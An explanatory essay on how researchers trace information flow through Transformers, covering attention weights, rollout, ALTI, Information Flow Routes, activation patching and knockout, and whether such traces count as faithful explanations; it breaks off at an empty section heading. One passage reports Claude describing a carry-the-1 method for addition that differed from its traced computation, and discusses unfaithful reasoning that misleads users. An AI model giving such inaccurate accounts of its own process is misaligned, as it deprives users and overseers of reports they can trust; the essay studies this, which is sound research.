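# Does tracing information flow explain a Transformer's output, and what must a faithful explanation show?

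## What does it mean to explain a Transformer's output?

A Transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure rather than programming it to do a particular task. Training then sets the network's weights, which are numerical parameters that may number in the billions. Interpretability is the study of how the trained network does what it does.

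A researcher can read every weight in a Transformer, record every intermediate number and rerun the same computation exactly, and still not know why the model gave one answer rather than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, and the physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a Transformer's implementation but rather little about its algorithm. On this account, an explanation answers a "why" question by compressing. A list of every multiplication would be accurate but nearly useless. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

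### How a Transformer predicts a token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments because it is small, each vector has 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these vectors, one layer after another. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

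Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the vectors that enter a layer, the update is:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information from every layer to later layers.

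Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. For the token at position i, a head assigns a weight a(i, j) to every position j up to and including i. The weights sum to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position i:

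Σⱼ a(i, j) · W x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, and W is a fixed matrix that determines which part of that vector the head copies and in what form. The weights come from comparing a query vector computed at position i with a key vector computed at each position j. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head reads from is therefore separable from what it moves. One pair of matrices sets the attention pattern, and a different pair sets the content.

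The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units (3,072 in GPT-2 small), passes each through a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values close to zero, and projects the result back to the original size. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

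After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term per attention head, one per MLP and one for the original token vector. We can therefore calculate how much each component directly raised or lowered a given token's logit. These direct contributions are only part of the explanation, because what a component adds in layer ten depends on what layers one to nine have added.

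### Four questions in one

One prompt that researchers have long used as a test case reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small continues it with "Mary". Asking why it did so could mean any of these:

1. Which inputs mattered?
2. By what route did they reach the output?
3. Why did the information take that route?
4. What did the model compute from what arrived?

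Input attribution methods address the first by scoring each token of the prompt. The scores might be high for "Mary" and for both occurrences of "John". Barez and colleagues note in their survey that such scores indicate which parts of the input matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

The route is the path the information took. "Mary" is near the start of the sentence and the prediction happens at the end, so at least one attention head must have carried information about the name forward, perhaps through other positions. A flow graph records these steps. Its nodes are token vectors or network components, and its weighted edges show how much each node contributed to the next. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph for each prediction by working backwards from the final vector and keeping only the edges above an importance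 threshold.

We can know that a head read from "Mary" without knowing why it didn't read from "John". An earlier head might have marked "John" as a name that had already occurred twice. Or the head might attend to the first name in a sentence, and would then fail on a reordered prompt. Either mechanism could produce the same edge from "Mary" to the final position. Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as constants for the prediction at hand, so their graph leaves out the comparison of queries and keys that produced those weights.

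The last question hardly arises for "Mary", since the model mostly has to copy the name. It is important for a prompt such as "36+59=". The relevant inputs are obvious, and information from both numbers has to reach the final position, but the model can't copy the answer because 95 appears nowhere in the prompt. Heavy edges from "36" and "59" would fit both a model that had memorised an addition table and one that adds column by column. The edge for an MLP shows how much the block contributed, but not what the block did to the vector.

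A flow graph is therefore meant to show the routes information takes through the model. Tracing those routes back to the input also gives some indication of which inputs mattered. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues divides the research similarly, into methods that localise the inputs and components responsible for a prediction and methods that decode what the internal vectors represent. The two categories overlap, because some newer graphs use features as their nodes. Features are directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for a recognisable concept, so these graphs show content as well as routes.

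### Internal and written reasoning

"Reasoning" has two easily confused senses in work on language models. Internal reasoning is the set of intermediate results that the network computes and uses to produce an output. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model produces before its answer.

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It reports that one path estimates the sum while a parallel path computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from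 text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it. The company also says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the two paths may not be a complete explanation.

That description came after the answer and could not have influenced it. A chain of thought, however, is written before the answer. Suppose the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and then "95". Each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, and attention heads at later positions can read from it, so the written steps may have helped the model reach 95. It may also be that the internal paths would have produced 95 without them, and the text would look the same in both cases. Either way, the model reasons internally, since the network has to compute the written steps too.

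### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most researchers judge explanations using terms from an older debate about text classifiers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the paper's example, a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Those reasons may be convincing, but nothing ties them to what the other model did. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is similarly plausible because it describes a correct method of addition, but according to Anthropic's trace, Claude used a different method.

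People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because highlighted content words go with correct answers, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the model relied on.

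*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that is stricter about causes. An explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another, but it need not report every internal computation. This is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's closing point that any explanation simplifies and so loses something, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, instead of expecting a yes or no. Formal tests of faithfulness try to apply these ideas, often by changing an input or an internal value and checking what happens to the output.

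A persuasive but unfaithful explanation does harm because people act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but wrong, the judge may uphold a decision whose real basis nobody has examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The car's written reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead, so engineers who rely on it look for the wrong fault.

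Experiments suggest that users are poorly equipped to protect themselves from unfaithful explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, in which explanations increased reliance on a model's answers whether the answers were correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking facts consulted the underlying evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People were more careful when they noticed flaws, but a fluent unfaithful explanation may not have any that they can see. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes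 an earlier study in which users who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. None of these experiments measured harm outside the laboratory, but they support the general concern raised in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

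### Is a route a reason?

Some researchers who trace information flow present the result as an explanation. Ferrando and Voita explicitly propose to explain a model's predictions by means of routes, and their approach has two advantages. The routes come from the model's own computation on the given prompt rather than from an account composed afterwards, and they are available for any prediction without a researcher having to design a special set of prompts first. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, sets stricter requirements but still expects a trace to meet them and so count as an explanation. The trace must explain the choice of token to the person reading it, and it must be complete enough to include whatever decided that token. Ideally, it is also small enough for a person to read.

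Critics worry that one can know exactly what information passed through a system and still misunderstand what the system did with it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, using text classifiers built in two stages. A selector picks out some words of the input, and a predictor sees only those words and makes the decision. By the standards of the time, the selected words were a faithful explanation because nothing else reached the predictor. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions of the words it picks, such as early in the text for one class and late for another. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the selected positions alone. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, it correctly predicted one system's decisions 69%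 of the time and another's 54%. They conclude that a correct record of what passed between two parts of a system can be misread, though they acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the predictors used the signal. An edge in a flow graph is a similar kind of record and could be misread in the same way.

Others object that routes are incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, requires a continuous, step-by-step causal chain from the cause to the behaviour. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a still narrower standard that some researchers have proposed, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal pathway from input to output. Their example is induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. To help predict "B" after "ABABA", an induction head finds an earlier "A" and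 reads from the token after it. Under the narrower standard, an explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from reading an earlier "B" to predicting one. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that this standard would exclude most early work in the field and that few had adopted it. They also warn that a complete explanation of a complex system would be too cumbersome to use, so some selection is unavoidable.

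Hardly anyone holds either position in its pure form. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) introduces FlowTracer, a method that extracts routes from attention patterns and uses them to decide which tokens to reward in training, but the paper explicitly does not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning. Ferrando and Voita trace routes but also examine what particular heads do. On the other side, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an explanation needs an accurate causal chain, which people must also interpret correctly.

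The remaining disagreement is largely about how much a route leaves unexplained, which probably varies with the task. For the answer "Mary", a route explains much of the output once we know that the head at its end copies names, but it doesn't explain why the head copies that name rather than another. For 36+59, a route showing that both numbers reach the final position explains very little about why the output is 95.

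## How is the flow of information traced?

The simplest way to trace information flow is to look at the attention pattern. The model already computes it, and a heatmap over the text makes it easy to read. Most other tracing methods were first developed to fix some defect in this one.

### Attention weights

By 2019, many papers presented attention heatmaps as explanations. If a model judged a film review negative and gave "waste" a high attention weight, readers could conclude that "waste" was the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such conclusions in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which predate the Transformer and read a text word by word while updating a running state. Their networks read each text in both directions, and then one attention layer took a weighted average of the states at all the words. A classifier made its prediction from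 that average.

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, and with the effect of deleting words one at a time. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For recurrent models, the average correlation between weights and gradients was below 0.5 on every dataset and about zero on one question-answering task.

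If attention weights explain a prediction, changing them should also change the prediction. For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, shifting the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the output practically the same. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably determined the prediction there, and changing the weights did change it.

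Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations Jain and Wallace reported but not their argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, so a trained model might never produce the alternative weights. The search for alternatives was also too easy, because an average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention provides one of several possible explanations, and that finding a second does not make the first false.

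Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned weights, so attention could explain very little there. On the other datasets, they used the recurrent model's weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. For the diabetes records, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On three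 of the four, the simple network did much worse with these new weights than with the original ones.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that two models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, and they say this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace's results are also partly due to the recurrent part of the network, which has little to do with explanation itself. After a network has read a review in both directions, its state at "was" may already contain information about "waste", so attention to "was" can still pass that information on. Consistent with this, when Jain and Wallace removed the recurrent part and applied attention to individual word vectors, the average correlations between attention and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

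Transformers have the same difficulty in every layer after the first, because each layer takes as input vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues encountered it in *LLMs Explain't* (2026), when they tried to use attention maps to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". By the middle layers, the vector at each position was much less similar to the embedding of the token that started there. The maps also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the scores used to compute the attention weights. A sensible-looking map is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the relation the map seems to show.

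However, the paper gives no figures for either result. Lower similarity also doesn't prove that a token's identity is gone, because the information can survive in a form that a simple comparison doesn't detect. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) cite earlier work that used a learned linear map to recover the original tokens from hidden layers with high accuracy.

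Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations but test them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation, then removes the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes. The removal test provides evidence of faithfulness that the weights alone could not.

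### Attention rollout

If deeper layers read mixtures, one remedy is to track what went into each mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, do this with attention rollout. It treats the attention weights as the proportions in which each layer mixes its inputs, and traces any later vector back to the original tokens.

The weights leave out the residual stream. Rollout accounts for this by averaging each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for every position keeping what it has. It then multiplies the results across layers:

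Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â(last) · … · Â(2) · Â(1)

Each row of R gives every input token's share of the vector at one position. Abnar and Zuidema first average the attention of all the heads in a layer, so each layer has a single matrix A.

Take a model with two tokens and two layers, in which a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The first row of each attention matrix must then be (1, 0). Suppose that the second row is (0.6, 0.4) in layer one and (0.2, 0.8) in layer two. Averaging with the identity turns these into (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9). The last position therefore takes 0.1 of its content from position one, which contains only token 1, and 0.9 from its own earlier vector, which was 0.3 token 1 and 0.7 token 2:

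0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.37, 0.63)

Rollout attributes 37% of the final vector to token 1 and 63% to token 2. Without the identity matrix, the same calculation gives 68% and 32%. Which token ranks higher therefore depends on the assumption that the residual stream and the attention block contribute equally, which need not hold.

Abnar and Zuidema also offer a variant, attention flow, that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. The amount that can pass along a path is the smallest capacity on it rather than the product of the weights. In the example, 0.1 can flow from token 1 through position one and 0.3 through position two, for a total of 0.4, while 0.7 can flow from token 2. The totals need not sum to one. Attention flow is much slower than rollout on long texts, because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the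 square.

Rollout and attention flow both improved on raw attention in the original tests. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, then blanked out each token in turn to see how much the prediction depended on it. For the final layer, the rank correlation between these effects and each method's scores was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. The advantage nearly vanished on a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment, where they compared the scores with gradients instead and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

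*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention and for not using a benchmark whose relevance scores were independent of the model. The first criticism is fair, but the second matters less for faithfulness, because human judgements about which words are relevant would mainly test whether an explanation is plausible.

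The original tests used Transformers whose positions could read in both directions. In a model like GPT-2, later positions can read from the first token but the first token can read only from itself, so rollout shifts credit towards the start of the text. If the example had twelve layers and every layer after the first were like layer two, token 2's share of its own final vector would fall to 0.7 × 0.9¹¹, or about 22%. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for how many positions each token can read from.

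### Weighing the vectors that attention moves

Rollout also doesn't account for the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, and correcting the weights can't fix this. If the transformed vector W x(j) is close to zero, it contributes almost nothing, even with an attention weight of 0.9.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole product in BERT, a Transformer from 2018 that reads a text in both directions. BERT's heads often put very high weights on the marker that separates two passages, which had puzzled researchers because changing those weights made no difference to BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's transformed vectors were short, and tended to be shorter where the weights were higher, so the marker added little to the heads' output. Common words also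 had shorter vectors than rare ones, but the weights showed no such pattern.

Scoring vectors by length ignores their direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though they add up to very little. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà point this out, and add that a few coordinates with unusually large values can dominate a vector's ordinary length. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), splits the output of an attention block into one vector for each position the block read from, then scores each vector by how close it is to their sum. The calculation includes the position's own residual vector, so ALTI measures the balance between old and new information instead of assuming an even split.

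ALTI combines layers by multiplying matrices, as rollout does, so Ferrando and colleagues could compare different scores while keeping the multiplication the same. They deleted the highest-scoring words from short film-review sentences and measured how far BERT's confidence in its prediction fell, averaged over several deletion sizes. The drop was 0.07 with attention weights, 0.13 with vector lengths and 0.30 with ALTI's distances, so much of rollout's weakness on this test came from its use of attention weights.

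### From scores to routes

ALTI ends with a score for each input token. Ferrando and Voita's Information Flow Routes borrows ALTI's measure of closeness but uses it to decide which edges of the flow graph to keep. If a vector y is the sum of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, the importance of each is:

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's coordinates. A vector close to the total gets a high score, and a vector whose distance from the total exceeds the total's length gets zero.

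Suppose z₁ = (4, 1) and z₂ = (1, 1). Their sum is y = (5, 2), with ‖y‖ = 7. The distance from z₁ to y is 1 + 1 = 2, so its proximity is 7 − 2 = 5. The distance from z₂ to y is 4 + 1 = 5, so its proximity is 7 − 5 = 2. The importances are 5/7 and 2/7.

Ferrando and Voita apply this rule from the top of the network downwards:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position.
2. List the vectors that add up to it. For an MLP step these are the MLP's output and the vector that was already there. For an attention step there is one vector for each head and each position it read from, plus the residual vector.
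3. Compute their importances and keep the edges above a threshold, adding up the heads that connect the same two positions.
4. Move to the nodes at the other end of the surviving edges and repeat until the search reaches the input tokens.

An example of the method uses the "Mary" prompt in GPT-2 small with a threshold of 0.04. The model has to run only once, because everything else is arithmetic on numbers recorded during that run.

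The threshold applies to each edge separately. A chain of three edges with an importance of 0.1 each would be kept, although multiplying along the chain, as rollout does, would give it a thousandth of the total. A hundred edges with an importance of 0.01 each would all be removed, even if together they supplied the entire vector. MLP edges pass the threshold more easily than attention edges because the method treats an MLP as one piece but divides an attention block among its heads. Ferrando and Voita suggest that separate thresholds might help but did not try them.

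A more basic problem is that a vector's share of a sum can differ greatly from its effect on the output. If z₁ stays at (4, 1) and z₂ changes to (−1, 1), the sum y is (3, 2), with ‖y‖ = 5. The distance from z₁ is 2, for a proximity of 3, while the distance from z₂ is 5, for a proximity of 0. The importances are therefore 1 and 0, and the search discards z₂ at any threshold. But if the output is the first coordinate minus the second, it is 3 − 2 = 1 with both vectors present, and removing z₂ triples it to 4 − 1 = 3.

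The first example has the opposite fault, because z₂ = (1, 1) had an importance of 2/7 but the same output would be 3 with or without it. Using vector lengths as scores would not fix this, since (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are equally long. None of these scores accounts for how the rest of the network uses the sum.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extends the tracing to the output with a method called ALTI-Logit. The method first calculates how much each vector moved by attention raises or lowers the logit of the predicted token. In the second example above, this would give 3 for z₁ and −2 for z₂, which correctly add up to 1. ALTI-Logit then uses ALTI to divide each contribution among the input tokens. In the paper's illustration, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the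 first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

Researchers can also apply ALTI-Logit to the difference between two logits to explain why a model predicts one token rather than another. For example, when GPT-2 small continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have", "report" gets the highest score, and it is the noun that the verb must agree with. Plain ALTI cannot make this comparison because it does not include the output layer.

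ALTI-Logit still relies on shares for the mixing in earlier layers, and its token scores leave out the MLPs' contributions to the logit. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues mention newer attempts to extend the decomposition through the MLPs with linear approximations. ALTI, ALTI-Logit, Information Flow Routes and Anthropic's feature-based attribution graphs all hold constant the attention weights and the rescaling in layer normalisation. Because the attention weights are fixed, none of these methods counts a token's effect on where later heads attend.

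### Tracing by intervention

An intervention changes something and lets the network recompute everything downstream, including the attention patterns. The simplest version deletes an input token. This can show that the token mattered, but not which route its influence took through the network. A sentence with a word missing may also be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Activation patching works inside the network and inserts a value that the model has actually computed. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and records its internal values. They then run the first prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its output on the second prompt. If f is the model's output, x the first prompt, x̃ the second and c the component, the effect is:

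f(x) − f(x | c(x) replaced by c(x̃))

For the "Mary" prompt, the second prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in it, so there is no repetition to rule out "John". If inserting one head's output from the Alice run into the original run makes "Mary" less likely relative to "John", that head was passing on something that depends on the repetition of "John", even if its vector was only a small part of the sum it was added to. Patching can also detect a component that works by changing where a later head attends.

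The result of patching always depends on the second prompt. If a component produces the same vector on both prompts, replacing it doesn't change the output, however much the model relies on it. In the example with z₂ = (−1, 1), a second prompt that also gave (−1, 1) would give an effect of zero, although removing the vector changes the output from 1 to 3. Patching is therefore useful for isolating what is specific to a task, but it can miss components that the prediction needed.

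Ferrando and Voita, who present their own method as an alternative to patching, argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast prompt. One of their examples uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Earlier researchers used prompts in which the first year ended in 01 as the contrast, but Ferrando and Voita object that a model still has to compare numbers to continue after 01. In their flow graphs, the heads responsible for the comparison were about as active with 01 as with the original prompts, and less active with 00. This shows that the choice of contrast matters, though they measured the difference with their own method and did not rerun the patching. It seems to be more a reason to choose the contrast prompt carefully than a defect of patching.

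Their other two criticisms are harder to answer. One is that patching takes a lot of computation, because each patch needs a new run of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so testing every component at each of the 14 tokens in the "Mary" prompt would take 2,184 runs, and testing the connections between components would take many more. On a batch of 50 such prompts, the automated patching method ACDC took 8 minutes to find the important connections, while Information Flow Routes took 5 seconds. The other criticism is self-repair, in which later components sometimes compensate when an intervention disables an earlier one. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the disabled component did little in the normal run.

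Attention knockout tests the connection between two positions. The researcher sets a head's attention score for that connection to minus infinity before the softmax turns scores into weights. The weight becomes zero, so the later position can no longer read from the earlier one through that head. Doing this for every head in a layer, or in several neighbouring layers, blocks the connection more completely. If the probability of "Mary" drops sharply when the final position cannot read from the earlier "Mary", the model's answer depended on that connection.

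Knockout needs no second prompt, and one run tests one connection or group of connections. Testing every connection separately takes a lot of computation for long texts, so researchers usually need some idea of where to look. Blocking a connection also raises the head's other weights, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The change in the output therefore combines the effect of losing one source with the effect of giving the others more weight. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a related method, Value Zeroing, which avoids this by setting the vector that a token passes on to zero and leaving the weights unchanged. It then measures how much the output of the whole layer, including the MLP, changes.

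A knockout with no effect is hard to interpret. Information about "Mary" may have reached another position in an earlier layer and travelled from there to the end of the prompt, in which case blocking the direct connection would change nothing. A large effect is better evidence, but it shows only that the output depends on some information from that position, which could be the name itself or just the fact that a name occurred there.

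| Method | What it measures | What it holds fixed | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How strongly a head reads from each position | The recorded run | The vectors moved, and earlier mixing |
| Attention rollout | Each input token's share of a later vector, by attention weight | The recorded weights, and an equal split between attention and the residual stream | The vectors moved, the MLPs and differences between heads |
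| Vector lengths | The size of what a head takes from each position | The recorded weights | Direction, and so cancellation |
| ALTI | Each input token's share of a later vector, by closeness to the sum | The recorded weights and normalisation | The MLPs and the output layer |
| Information Flow Routes | Which vectors make up most of each sum, working back from the output | The recorded weights and normalisation | What later layers read from the sum, and many small contributions |
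| ALTI-Logit | Each input token's contribution to a logit through attention | The recorded weights and normalisation | Effects on where later heads read, and the MLPs' contributions |
| Activation patching | The change in output when one internal value comes from another prompt | The input and all other values not downstream of the change | Whatever is the same on both prompts, and work hidden by self-repair |
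| Attention knockout | The change in output when heads cannot read from a position | The input and all values not downstream of the block | What the connection carried, and alternative routes |

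## How much have traced flows explained?

Flow tracing is easiest to judge on tasks that researchers already partly understand. By 2023, they had used patching to find the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete the "Mary" prompt. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the name that remains. Another patching study had found the heads that help the model choose a later year in the prompt about a war that began in 1732.

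### Finding the known heads

Ferrando and Voita ran Information Flow Routes on both tasks and counted how often each head appeared in the routes. On the name task, the routes consisted largely of heads from the patching circuit. On the year task, the heads known from patching were among the most frequent. Both sets of routes also contained other heads, and on the name task a few of these appeared for nearly every prompt. These few heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the counts for contrasting prompts with three different names, which suggests that they aren't specific to this task.

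This is a good result for a method that is much faster than automated patching. The method also needs no contrast prompt, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text. In Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, the routes for function words such as "the" clustered by part of speech, while those for nouns and verbs overlapped much more.

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the method to test whether the multilingual model BLOOM-560M handles the name task in the same way in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head appeared in the English routes and in the Chinese routes was 0.72, compared with 0.48 for an unrelated English task. They then used patching to confirm that the shared heads had the same functions in both languages. They caution that flow routes tend to include more general-purpose components than patching does, which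 may be why even unrelated tasks correlated at 0.48.

A broader comparison was less favourable. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used each method to rank a model's connections by importance. They kept only the top-ranked connections, replaced the values of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved from normal. The scores below combine results for circuits of many sizes, and zero is best. Attribution patching, the main competitor, uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

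| Task | Model | Information Flow Routes | Attribution patching | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Choosing the name | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Choosing the name | Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Choosing the name | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Harder science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

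Part of the gap comes from the test, because patching misses whatever is the same on both prompts, and flow routes contain many such connections. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit so they could check the connections directly. On that model, Information Flow Routes and the version of attribution patching in the table both scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But on the name task, flow routes did worse than a random ranking in the two largest models, so their success in GPT-2 small is little evidence that they work in larger ones. Attribution patching also needs only a few runs of the model, so flow routes lose most of their speed advantage.

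### How a fact reaches the answer

Researchers have learned more by blocking connections and then examining what had passed through them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they took about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly and used attention knockout to stop the final position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words. They blocked these connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28.

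Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the final position in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while blocking the flow from the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The final position therefore seems to receive information about what is being asked before it receives information about the subject. Some information may have taken other routes, so these figures could understate how much the answer depended on each source.

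Knockout alone could not show what information the final position received. Geva and colleagues therefore multiplied intermediate vectors by the model's output matrix to see which words each vector would predict if it were the final one. For "Iron Man", the top words at the subject's last token included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention in ten layers cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore seem to add facts about the subject to its vector.

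Attention heads then pick out the fact the sentence asks for. In 68% of the sentences, at least one attention block added to the final position a vector whose top word was the model's answer. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word.

This three-step account (the MLPs add facts, the final position takes in the relation, and the heads extract the answer) is among the best results of flow tracing, but it may not describe every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of model families, also finds that early MLPs matter for storing facts in GPT-style models, but that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

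### How a model uses examples in its prompt

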